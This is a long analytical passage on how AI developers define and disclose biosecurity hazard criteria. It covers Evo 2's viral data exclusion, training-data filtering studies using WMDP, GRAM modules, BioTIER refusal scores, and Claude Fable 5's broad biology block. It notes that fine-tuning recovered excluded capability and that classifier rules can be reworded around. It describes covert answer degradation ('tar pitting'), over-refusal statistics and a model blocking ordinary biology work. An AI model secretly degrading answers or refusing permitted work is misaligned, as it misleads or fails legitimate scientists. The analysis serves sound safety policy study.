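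The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, has made the fullest disclosure. In February 2025 it released Evo 2, a model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from across the living world. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, reports that the developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as humans, plants and yeast. They kept the genomes of bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. They wanted to avoid spreading the ability to design dangerous human viruses through a model that anyone could download.

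The Evo 2 team also checked whether the exclusion worked. The model was bad at predicting the sequences of the excluded viruses, and its scores did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses functioned. When the team tried to get it to produce such proteins, the results were effectively random. The team published the model's parameters, the training code and the whole dataset, so outsiders can repeat these tests and see exactly which genomes are missing.

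Access to the dataset is useful because descriptions of the exclusion differ. Arc Institute's announcement of the model, *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), says that the scientists excluded "pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms", which would include disease-causing bacteria. The Evo 2 paper mentions excluding only viruses, and its account of how the team collected bacterial genomes doesn't describe leaving out pathogens. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe the excluded viruses as those known to infect humans. A plant virologist reading that description would expect Evo 2 to have been trained on plant viruses, although the paper's own description implies that they were excluded. She can check the dataset to find out, which users of GPT-4o can't do with that model's training data.

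Because the reasoning is published, she could also object to it. It concerns human viruses, but the rule removes viruses that infect tomatoes and honeybees as well. There may be a good answer, since viruses sometimes move between hosts and a broad rule is easier to apply than a narrow one.

Arc consulted outsiders, but this was not independent review. Brixi and colleagues worked with experts who had raised concerns after the first Evo model. Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a Stanford professor and co-author of the Evo 2 paper, helped with responsible development, as did members of her lab. The basic exclusion had been in place since the first Evo, before this collaboration began. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* as *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), a year after the model's release and long after the training data had been chosen.

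*Protein Set Transformer* describes a model for studying viruses, whose developers made the opposite choice and kept the viral data. They argued that only 0.2% of the viruses in their training set infect humans, that only four of those are on a US list of bioterrorism agents, and that about 1% infect mammals, the most likely source of new human diseases. They also noted that training doesn't take a virus's host into account. Because both teams published what they did and why, a sceptic can dispute the decision, for example by replying that even four such agents could be too many.

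Published exclusions have attracted criticism. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, which gives ESM3 and Evo as examples, reports that some experts doubt that leaving out pathogen data greatly limits dangerous capabilities, since design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. If these experts are right, the exclusions make the models less useful to virologists while adding very little safety.

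It would be unfair to hold OpenAI to exactly Arc's standard, because Arc's rule is easy to publish partly because it is crude. Genomes in public databases come with the name of the organism, so Arc could write its rule in a few words and apply it mechanically. Scientific papers are not labelled by how much they would help a terrorist, so a text filter needs a judgement about each document, and finer judgements need longer and more complicated rules.

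### How far each developer goes

The table shows how much developers have disclosed about particular models. The Anthropic row refers to the company's 2025 filtering study, which used experimental models, so it doesn't show what Anthropic removes from Claude's training data.

| Developer and model | Says it filters | Topic list | Labelling rules | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Yes | Broad headings only | None given | None given |
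| Anthropic, 2025 experiment | Yes | CBRN weapons | Method described | Accuracy score on test documents |
| EvolutionaryScale, ESM3-open | Yes | Viruses and select agents | Official list for select agents | No error rate, but effect on virus benchmarks measured |
| Arc Institute, Evo 2 | Yes | Viruses that infect eukaryotes | Host organism, with the dataset public | No error rate, but effect on virus predictions measured |

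Even Arc does not reach the fourth level. Its tests measure how the exclusion affected the model, but they don't count the genomes that the team wrongly kept or removed. Such mistakes are possible even with a simple rule, because Evo 2's training data includes DNA from mixed environmental samples, which could contain unlabeled viruses. The paper's description of how the team cleaned these samples doesn't mention a search for them. The model's random output on human viruses suggests that few remained in the data.

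Four cases are too few to show that Arc was open because it is a non-profit. EvolutionaryScale, for example, is a company and still named its topics.

For general-purpose models, practice varies even within one company. In its system card for GPT-5, which came out in the same month as gpt-oss, OpenAI again says that it used the Moderation API and safety classifiers on its training data. That paragraph gives sexual content involving minors as an example and doesn't mention weapons, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI applied the CBRN filter to GPT-5.

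For Google and Meta, the best available evidence is still O'Brien and colleagues' August 2025 finding that no developer had given precise details. That may no longer be true of the 2026 system cards, and a company whose card doesn't mention filtering may still do it.

### A shared language for safeguards

Scientists could more easily compare companies if every company described its restrictions in the same terms. The Frontier Model Forum attempted to provide common terms in its July 2025 taxonomy, which sorts safeguards by what they do, such as limiting what a model knows, shaping how it behaves, monitoring its use or controlling who has access. Readers can now look up the difference when one company reports "data filtering" and another reports "targeted unlearning".

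But this taxonomy classifies safeguards, whereas a separate proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels grades the hazard of the knowledge itself. The Forum says that developers may filter out detailed protocols for engineering pathogens, procedures for turning them into weapons, and "other biological knowledge that could enable harmful outcomes". The first two categories are fairly narrow, but the third could cover most of microbiology. Two companies could both follow this description and produce models with very different knowledge of biology.

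The Forum limits its concern to severe, large-scale catastrophes such as the use of a bioweapon, which excludes facts that would help only a poisoner with a single victim. Within that scope, it leaves the hard choices to each company. It warns that monitoring filters may have a high rate of false positives (harmless requests treated as hazardous) but sets no limit on that rate. It also describes its list as not prescriptive and does not say which combination of safeguards is best.

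This modesty is defensible, since the Forum called its taxonomy preliminary and companies can hardly agree on standards before they agree on vocabulary. But the disagreement about substance has lasted. Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that developers and policymakers had still not set clear and consistently applied boundaries around the riskiest capabilities. They cite an analysis of 57 leading AI tools for biology that found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how accessible its developers had made it. If developers were applying similar hazard criteria, the more dangerous tools should have been harder to get.

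Companies that sell synthetic DNA have had similar trouble screening orders for dangerous sequences under US government guidance. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* records complaints that companies applied the guidance inconsistently because the government did not maintain its own list. A common vocabulary probably won't make AI developers more consistent.

Two of the experimental techniques in the taxonomy would also make published criteria less useful. In "false learning", a developer trains a model on plausible but wrong information about dangerous procedures. In "tar pitting", the system gives a suspicious user slower or worse answers without telling her. The Frontier Model Forum notes that both could mislead legitimate researchers, and neither is established practice. A biologist whose answers are secretly degraded, unlike one who gets a refusal, doesn't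 know she has anything to complain about and may blame her own experiment. A developer that used either technique would need to say so publicly, or users could no longer learn from its published rules how it treats them.

### Whether published criteria would help attackers

The main objection to publishing more, already raised against the publicity condition, is that a precise list of dangerous knowledge would guide people to it. A company that removed the most dangerous passages from its model would undermine that precaution by publishing such a list.

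This objection is strong for some disclosures and weak for others. Disclosing that a filter exists doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Listing the pathogens it covers would add almost nothing, because governments already publish such lists. The database behind *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* combines lists from the United States, the European Union and the Australia Group, an association of countries that coordinate export controls, and contains 39 groups of regulated pathogens. OpenAI could have said which of these its filter covers without giving terrorists new information.

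The objection is much stronger against publishing labelling rules. If a rule keeps papers about one laboratory step and removes papers about the next, a reader could infer that weapon-makers struggle with the second step. Publishing the labelled examples would be even riskier, since some of them are the hazardous text itself.

The case for secrecy is weaker for rules that filter training data than for rules that classify live requests. An attacker who knows the detailed rules for a live classifier can reword his requests until they pass, which is a good reason for Anthropic to be careful with the unpublished classifier rules for Fable 5. Once a model has finished training, nobody can reword the documents that the filter removed. An attacker could still learn from the filter's rules what an open-weight model lacks, but he would have guessed a gap as broad as human viruses without them.

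Scientists mostly need to know how much harmless material a filter removes. A company can publish that error rate without revealing which hazardous topics the filter misses, which attackers would like to know.

A single overall false positive rate can hide a filter's effect on a particular field. A filter that wrongly removes 5,000 of a million harmless biology papers has an overall rate of only 0.5%. But if 10,000 of the million papers are about virology, and 4,000 of those are removed, the filter has removed 40% of virology and about 0.1% of everything else. Virologists could see this only if the company reported the rate for each field.

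All this points towards disclosure in layers. The public would get the categories, the reasons for them, the amount of text removed and the false positive rate by field. Vetted reviewers would also see the full labelling rules, a sample of labelled documents and the miss rate for each hazardous topic. The company would keep secret only what an attacker could use.

One weakness of layered disclosure is that the public has to trust the reviewers. If the company picks them, can remove them and decides what they may say, their review adds little to the company's own assurances. Reviewers would need to be free to publish an unfavourable verdict, even if they couldn't publish all the evidence for it. It would also help if some were working scientists in the fields that lose the most material to filtering, since biosecurity specialists may not notice if a filter removes half of plant virology.

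The secrecy argument can't justify most of the gaps in the table. OpenAI could have named the regulated pathogens its filter covers, said how many documents it removed and reported how often it removed harmless ones, without publishing its labelling rules. Companies may have other reasons for silence, such as the cost of measuring errors properly or a wish to keep methods from competitors. A company that relies on those reasons should say so, since they are much less persuasive than the fear of helping terrorists.

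### Which conditions publication can meet

Publishing hazard criteria can fully meet only one of Daniels and Sabin's four conditions, publicity, and only if the company publishes its reasons as well as its rules. Arc comes close with Evo 2. Any biologist could predict that Arc's rule would exclude a newly discovered virus if it infects bats and keep it if it infects bacteria. The same biologist couldn't predict whether the gpt-oss filter would keep an ordinary review article about influenza.

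Publication helps a company meet the condition of relevant reasons but does not guarantee that it will. Outsiders can notice a mismatch, such as a rule that covers both human and plant viruses but is justified by a reason about human viruses. But a company can still publish a bad reason or omit the one it acted on.

Publishing hazard criteria doesn't give scientists a way to appeal them. The plant virologist can read Arc's rule, find it too broad and write a convincing article about it, but Arc doesn't have to reply. Because Evo 2 is open, she can train it further on plant viruses herself, but other people can train it further too. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained Evo 2 on data from 110 viruses that infect humans and recovered a modest part of the ability that Arc had tried to keep out. Users of a closed model can't undo an exclusion this way, which makes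 the exclusion safer but leaves an honest scientist more dependent on the company's willingness to listen.

Publishing criteria also doesn't ensure that a developer follows them. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that outsiders can't easily judge what a model is capable of without access to its training data, and for most commercial models the developer decides whether to allow that access. A company can also disclose something about one model and omit it for the next. OpenAI mentioned a CBRN filter in its account of gpt-oss's training data but not in the equivalent paragraph about GPT-5.

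## What controlled filtering experiments show about drawing the line

Outsiders can't tell which papers a company has removed from a commercial model's training data, but experiments can show what such removal does. Researchers train two models from scratch in the same way, except that one never learns from the text a filter picks out. Any consistent difference between the models is probably due to the filter. Four such studies appeared between August 2025 and July 2026. The researchers mostly wanted to know whether they could keep a model ignorant of a subject, but to test this they had to decide what belonged to that subject, which is the decision the companies' critics care about. People affiliated with Anthropic worked on all of the studies except the one by O'Brien and colleagues.

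### Who wrote the questions

Both of the 2025 studies relied on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions, 1,520 on biology and the rest on cybersecurity and chemistry. The lead authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and the University of California, Berkeley. Their many co-authors included staff of other universities, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers.

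Academics and technical consultants first worked out the stages someone might go through to develop a biological weapon, from choosing an agent to building and testing it. They then wrote questions about what such a person might need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

Li and colleagues distinguished three levels of hazard because publishing an exam on the most dangerous knowledge would have been self-defeating. They want models to keep general biology, such as the function of mitochondria, and to lack anything like instructions for making smallpox. Their WMDP exam covers the level in between, which includes expert virology. They expect that a model ignorant of the middle level will probably be ignorant of the top level too. Some evidence supports this. The team dropped 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and the two models it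 tested did about as well on those as on the published ones.

This design is awkward for anyone who uses WMDP to define hazard, because experts had checked the biology questions to make sure they were safe to publish. Anyone who filters training data to lower a model's WMDP score is therefore removing knowledge that specialists were willing to publish, in the hope of removing more dangerous knowledge with it.

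Some of the choices were also plainly value judgements. Viral vectors are modified viruses that carry genes into cells, and doctors use them in gene therapy. Li and colleagues acknowledge these benefits, but they included the subject because they believed that wide public access to such information "is unlikely to provide significant value and could be actively harmful". Viral vectors account for 345 questions, more than a fifth of the biology set. In the formula for cut-offs, this amounts to setting *B*, the benefit lost by blocking an honest request, very low for members of the public. A gene therapist at a small clinic might set it much higher. The team was more hesitant in chemistry, where it wrote questions to measure hazardous knowledge but did not try to remove that knowledge from any model, because it was unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the damage to general ability.

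Later researchers inherited these choices. Li and colleagues had collected the biology papers on which they based their WMDP questions, so that others could use them to remove that knowledge from models. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 of these papers for their filter's keyword list. They measured the filter's success with WMDP questions. Anthropic's researchers used WMDP both to produce harmful documents for comparing classifiers and to test the finished models. Anjali Gopal is an author of both the benchmark and Anthropic's study.

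This isn't improper, since few people have the relevant expertise and a shared benchmark makes results easier to compare. But two filters that lower WMDP scores don't independently confirm that WMDP's line is in the right place. If that line is wrong for viral vectors, everyone who borrowed WMDP's questions or papers probably repeated the mistake.

### What the filters removed

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of spotting CBRN text. The simplest matched documents against a list of suspicious names, and the most expensive asked the large model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to apply a written constitution. Sonnet did best on the synthetic documents that Claude had written for the comparison. But when the researchers added it as a second check on real training documents, the filter stopped working, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered text.

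They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt and that a classifier may learn it better from labelled examples. If so, a company that published only its constitution would leave out some of what determines which papers it removes.

The researchers chose a smaller classifier trained on labelled examples and used it to filter the training data of a medium-sized model. The model answered 33.7% of the WMDP questions correctly without filtering and 30.8% with it. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. Filtering therefore cut the model's margin over chance from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the study's headline reduction of 33%.

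The effect is smaller than that figure makes it sound. On a test of 1,000 questions, the filtered model would give 29 fewer correct answers and keep two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Each accuracy score also has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could easily be 28% or 39%. WMDP has no section on nuclear or radiological weapons, so it can't show whether the filter removed knowledge of those.

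Another problem with the test is that a model can evidently gain points by spotting patterns in how people write exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, well above what either of Anthropic's models scored on the whole benchmark. Both models could have used such patterns, so the gap between them may well reflect real knowledge, but a gap of 2.9 points leaves little room for error.

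O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this by dropping questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and by running a second version of the test that didn't show the options together. Their own models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The strictest version of their pipeline used only the keyword list and removed every document that contained at least two of its terms, which included "pathogen". The filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A list that began with some 24,000 papers therefore determined what a model could learn from a collection of hundreds of millions of documents.

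The researchers deliberately removed too much rather than too little. In the last stage of training, which uses a higher proportion of specialised text, the keyword list alone removed 9.36% of documents. When a classifier reviewed the flagged documents, it kept almost half of them, and the share removed fell to 4.96%. This reduction came from the added review step, without any change in the researchers' view of which knowledge was dangerous. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

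The strictly filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the test without answer options. They also substantially resisted further training on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. This resistance makes filtering attractive for open-weight models.

The researchers tested whether the filtered models could still use hazardous facts from a prompt by having a Claude model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. This makes filtering less of a hindrance to honest scientists, because a virologist can still paste in a paper and ask for help with it, but an attacker who has the paper gets the same help. The virologist also has to know which paper she needs, and a filtered model is less able to tell her.

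### Harmless knowledge near the line

Both 2025 studies report that filtering did little or no harm to general ability, but this is less reassuring for a working virologist than it sounds.

Researchers often measure general ability with MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 topics, from law to physics. One topic is virology, so a model could fail it completely with little change to its average. When Li and colleagues tested their own unlearning method, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the MMLU average fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But when they looked at individual topics, they found that the model had also lost knowledge of introductory virology, and they said that the method "unlearns too much".

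Filtering is a different technique and might do less damage, but the filtering studies didn't settle whether it does. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college biology to represent harmless knowledge, and left out virology and medical genetics because those topics overlap with WMDP. That is reasonable if the aim is to check that unrelated knowledge survives, but it meant that the side effects weren't tested in the fields most likely to suffer. They acknowledge that removing so much text may affect models in ways that standard benchmarks don't capture.

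Chen and colleagues tested chemistry and biology questions, which are closer to the filtered material, and found no significant loss at their chosen cut-off. Performance in those subjects fell the most when they filtered too aggressively. They also replaced the removed documents with text from a larger pool, so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of examples. A company that had already used all the good biology text it could find would have no comparable replacement.

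The researchers also read samples of the flagged documents and judged that the filter had picked out what they wanted to remove. But they didn't report how many they read, and they were checking the filter against their own idea of hazard. An outside toxicologist might have disagreed about some of the samples.

### Removing a whole field

Data filtering works on subjects unrelated to weapons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes an attempt to remove medicine from a model's training data while keeping biology. The researchers chose medicine as a stand-in for hazardous subjects because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities.

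People made few of the decisions about individual words. The researchers used a tool that breaks down the internal activity of Gemma 2, a Google model, into thousands of features, each of which responds to certain kinds of text. One Claude model described the features, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. About 600 medical features remained after a quality check. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, and the label could then spread to neighbouring tokens. The researchers set these rules mostly by inspecting the results, then used the labels to train a small classifier that could filter the whole collection.

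The largest models in the study had 1.8 billion parameters. When the researchers replaced medical tokens with a blank marker, an unfiltered model could have predicted medical text as well as the resulting model with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, which the researchers call a 7,000-fold slowdown. Removing whole documents produced a slowdown of only about 30-fold. Each improvement in prediction takes more computing power than the last, so a 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't mean that the model knew 7,000 times less medicine. But the filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering also slightly reduced performance in biology, which borders the filtered material, and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

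Filtering out individual sentences is good news for scientists who worry about losing harmless research. A developer that can remove a few sentences from a paper has a weaker justification for discarding the whole paper, let alone every document that mentions pathogens twice. But sentence-level filtering would also be harder to inspect, because a published list of removed documents would no longer show what was missing.

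The best classifier still disagreed with the labels on about 11% of tokens, and even small amounts of additional labelling error made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the cut-off, so that the filter catches more of the target but also more related material. In the experiments, this worked for sufficiently large models, although performance also fell overall. A company with a poor classifier would therefore be tempted to remove more harmless biology than a company with a good one, even if their written criteria were identical.

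The medicine experiment also shows why a filter's effectiveness is little evidence that its target was right. The filter succeeded by the study's measures, but the model it produced would be useless to a doctor. The same method could presumably remove knowledge of toxicology, contraception or the history of a war if someone could label the text. A developer that reports a large drop on a benchmark has shown that it can enforce its criteria, but it still has to justify them.

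### One training run, several access decisions

A filtered model has the same gaps in its knowledge for every user. A company that wants to offer virology knowledge to vetted laboratories and withhold it from everyone else would have to train two models, which is very expensive for the largest ones. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). The researchers came mostly from the company AE Studio and worked with Anthropic.

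GRAM adds small modules to each layer of a model, one for each dual-use field. When the model trains on general text, its main parameters learn as usual. When it trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, but the main parameters learn only some of the time. In the main experiment, the main parameters were frozen for about half of the dual-use text, though Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this by describing them as frozen for all of it. Much of the specialised knowledge still collects in the module, which the developer can switch off or delete after training.

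Roland and colleagues first tried this on children's stories sorted by topic. With a topic's module switched off, the model predicted stories on that topic about as well as an ordinary model does after 77% of its training. A model never trained on the topic reached 78%. Both figures are high because predicting a story mostly takes knowledge of ordinary language, which a small model can learn from stories on other topics.

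They then trained models with 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for a company's private code. Again, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering, and the model did nearly as well on general text as one trained on everything.

The boundaries in this experiment came from the way libraries organise papers. The virology module learned from virology papers in Europe PMC, an online collection of biomedical research. The cybersecurity module learned from papers that the repository arXiv files under security, networking or operating systems. Like Arc's rule for Evo 2, these rules are easy to publish and apply, but broad. A networking paper on smoother video streaming could end up in the cybersecurity module, and a paper on a tomato virus could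 end up with the influenza research.

With four modules that can each be on or off, one training run gives 16 versions of the model. A hospital could have virology without cybersecurity, and a bank could have the reverse. Filtering combines the decision about how to sort the training text with the decision about who gets which knowledge, while modules separate them. The developer still has to sort the text once, before training, but someone else could later decide who gets which module, such as an expert panel or a public body that can't train a model itself. A successful appeal could also take effect without retraining.

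The boundary would not be so easy to redraw with modules. A plant virologist who needs one harmless part of the field would have to get the whole virology module, including the parts that worry biosecurity specialists, or get none of it. Smaller modules would help, and GRAM kept up to 20 topics separate in the stories experiment, but the developer would have to choose the divisions before training.

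GRAM also works better than filtering when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data. Filtering then treats an unlabelled virology paper as general text, so the model learns from it. In GRAM, every module trains on unlabelled text, and the researchers think that the virology module absorbs most of what resembles virology because it specialises in the subject. Models with GRAM modules switched off predicted the restricted text about as well as an ordinary model after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtered models. This is useful for safety, but it makes the boundary harder to publish. No person or written rule would have assigned those papers to a module, so a scientist couldn't work out from the labelling rules what knowledge the model holds with the virology module switched off.

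Anthropic says it has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some dual-use knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. Such entanglement would be most likely in the ordinary biology near the boundary, where removing knowledge would hurt scientists most.

### What small models and proxy tests leave open

The table compares the four studies by who or what drew the boundary and what harmless knowledge the researchers found missing.

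| Study | Largest model | What the researchers restricted | Who or what drew the boundary | Effect on harmless knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Medium-sized, no figure given | CBRN weapons | Anthropic's constitution and labelled examples | No significant loss at the chosen cut-off |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biothreat-related text | Keywords from WMDP's source papers, with a classifier in some versions | Minor in general tests, with virology left out |
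| *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* | 1.8 billion parameters | Medicine | Claude's sorting of another model's features | Slight loss in biology |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion parameters | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | Where the text came from and its subject category | Little loss in predicting general text |

These models are far smaller than commercial models. Both the token-level study and the GRAM study found that restrictions became more effective as models grew, but Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and one result at 5 billion parameters was out of line with the rest. The token-level researchers warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses. It might also learn the subject from only a handful of examples in a prompt.

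The tests also measure knowledge more than the ability to use it. Li and colleagues point out that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge a weapon-maker needs, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it has learned. A company that treated a high score as proof of danger would overestimate *H*, the harm of helping with a dangerous request, and set too strict a cut-off.

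How much filtering hinders science is even less certain. The four studies tested models on exam questions, text prediction and, in the medicine study, common health questions, where a Claude model graded the answers. None compared the research of virologists using a filtered model with that of colleagues using an unfiltered one. A company that says its filter barely hinders science is therefore guessing at *B*, and the scientists who would know best haven't had a chance to correct the guess.

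## What deployed models refuse and permit in biology

Anyone can ask a finished model questions and count the ones it answers, but it is hard to find out what a company removed from the model's training data. The largest such count comes from BioTIER, a benchmark released in July 2026 by SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation whose staff also worked on WMDP.

### How BioTIER scores a model

Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote BioTIER's 542 prompts by hand (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026). Experts reviewed each prompt in three rounds and kept only those on which they reached consensus.

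The prompts fall into three tiers. The top tier has 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens or evading the checks on DNA orders. SecureBio wants models to refuse these for almost everyone and developers to remove the material from training data. The middle tier has 149 prompts on dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses, which models should refuse for the public but answer for verified scientists. The bottom tier has 144 prompts that models should always answer. Of these, 60 are close to the boundary, on subjects like vaccines or the history of weapons programmes. The other 84 cover ordinary subjects such as stem cells and parasites.

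A model's refuse score is the share of the 398 prompts in the top and middle tiers that it refuses, and its permit score is the share of the 144 harmless prompts that it answers. Marshall and colleagues put every prompt to every model ten times. They counted a refusal if the developer's own filter stopped the request. Otherwise, three small models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. An answer with warnings counted as an answer, while a vague reply on a related subject counted as a refusal. The vote did not cover whether the answer was correct.

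A higher refuse score isn't always better, and models that refuse different things can get the same score. A model that scores 100% refuses every middle-tier question, which SecureBio thinks is right only for unverified users. A model that refused the whole top tier and answered the whole middle tier would score 249/398, or about 63%. A score of 70% could therefore come from a model that refuses every top-tier question but answers most middle-tier ones, or from one that refuses about 70% of each.

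SecureBio also had to make value judgements. Its middle tier includes standard methods for measuring how much virus is in a sample. It also includes templates for laboratory safety paperwork, on the grounds that they could help someone obtain controlled materials. Laboratory staff fill in these forms routinely, and some would presumably put them in the bottom tier. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting involves subjective judgement. Their consensus rule probably also hides some disagreement, since it would have excluded prompts that divided the experts.

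SecureBio shares the full set of prompts only with AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers. Virologists outside those groups can read the list of themes and a few examples, but they can't see most of the prompts they might object to. Several AI firms helped fund the set's development, although Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no role in the taxonomy or the analysis.

### Whether developers draw the same line

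Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. The table shows some of their results. Where a model has two refuse scores, they tested it again on 2 July.

| Developer | Model | Refuse score | Permit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9%, then 95.0% | 86–89% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 80.2%, then 68.0% | 95–98% at first test |
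| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 67.2%, then 52.3% | About 98–100% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5%, then 73.5% | About 98–100% |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 47.1% | About 98–100% |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 33.4% | About 98–100% |
| Mistral | Three models | 9.1–10.2% | About 98–100% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 5.6% | About 98–100% |

The 90-point gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates exaggerates how much developers disagree. Many of the models with low rates are old, small or open-weight, and their developers may have done little about biology, so the low rates don't show that they judged the questions safe. Anthropic's models vary almost as widely, with Claude Sonnet 4 refusing only 28.1%, because the company concentrates its strongest protections on its most capable models.

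A fairer comparison is among the four leading closed models that the researchers tested on the same day in July. Their refuse scores ranged from 52.3% for GPT-5.5 to 95.0% for Opus 4.8, a difference of about 170 of the 398 prompts. These developers all have safeguards for biology, but they clearly differ in what they refuse.

Individual developers also change what their models refuse. Within weeks, Gemini's refuse score had risen by 28 points, while GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 and Grok's by 12, though the underlying biology had not changed. Gemini's rise appears to come from a filter around the model, which now accounted for nearly all its refusals and had previously accounted for none. Its permit score barely changed, and SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* cites the result as evidence that a developer can make a model safer without making it less useful.

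But the stricter models refused most of the questions that the more relaxed ones refused, plus others. We wouldn't expect this overlap if hazard were purely a matter of taste. Developers seem to agree roughly on which questions are worse, but to differ over how bad a question must be before a model should refuse it. The formula for cut-offs would lead us to expect this from companies that share much of the evidence but weigh the two kinds of mistake differently.

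A statistical analysis of the refusals supports this reading. A model's overall refusal rate accounts for 61% of the variation between models. Another 10% is associated with the difference between practical and conceptual questions, since Anthropic's models also refuse many questions that ask only for an explanation. Two of xAI's models fit the pattern less well and refused a rather different set of questions from models with similar scores.

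Agreement about the order doesn't show that it is correct. Most of the 52 models answered every question on one top-tier theme, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety reasons. Even the four strictest models, all from Anthropic, answered up to 83% of the questions on that theme. Either the whole industry has overlooked a danger, or SecureBio's experts consider the theme catastrophic and the companies do not, and the scores aren't enough to tell which.

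The models agree on very few refusals. Every model refused the same 10 of the 398 prompts in at least seven of ten attempts, and only 4 prompts got a refusal every time. A company could reasonably say that its criteria rest on facts when it refuses those prompts, but not when it sets a boundary between what it refuses and what it answers that differs from the one set by a competitor with similar expertise.

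Some of the remaining variation may be arbitrary, reflecting neither facts nor values. Wybitul argues that systems sometimes make arbitrary choices when they have no information about who is asking or why. But some of the variation is deliberate. According to Digital Trends' summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to make their models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers. OpenAI was giving a lot of weight to *B*, the benefit lost by blocking an honest request. Anthropic made a very different tradeoff when it launched Claude Fable 5.

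### The block on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and temporarily suspended it that month in response to the US government. From the start, the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries.

Anthropic gave two kinds of reasons, one of which was the danger. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". The company added that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active chemical or biological weapons programmes.

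Anthropic wanted some block because of the danger, but much of the block's breadth was due to the launch date. A classifier that can tell a dangerous question from a harmless one takes weeks of refinement, and it also has to withstand people who try to trick it. Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back until the classifier was ready, but everyone else would then have waited weeks or months for the sake of the biologists. It released the model with a crude block, knowing this would frustrate biologists.

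In the following weeks, according to The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'*, users complained that harmless requests triggered the safeguards, which sometimes stopped a session mid-task. A critic writing in cremieux.xyz's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* accused the company of making strong claims about biological risk with little public evidence of competence in biology. He worried that regulators might impose the same restrictions on every future model.

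In early August, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's constitution. Staff had produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use requests. The company described the experts who had commented on the rules as diverse but didn't name them. It also didn't say how many were working biologists, whether a toxicologist had seen the rules on toxicology, what the experts advised or whether it had rejected any of their advice.

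The update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. Fable 5 would now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and would give doctors and nurses more support with clinical tasks. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design would still trigger a fallback, and Anthropic said the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic promised trusted access for users in those fields, and it now has a Life Sciences Verification Program. In a September report quoted by KEYT, a California broadcaster, the company still described Fable 5's safeguards as restricting "a wide range of dual-use biological research queries".

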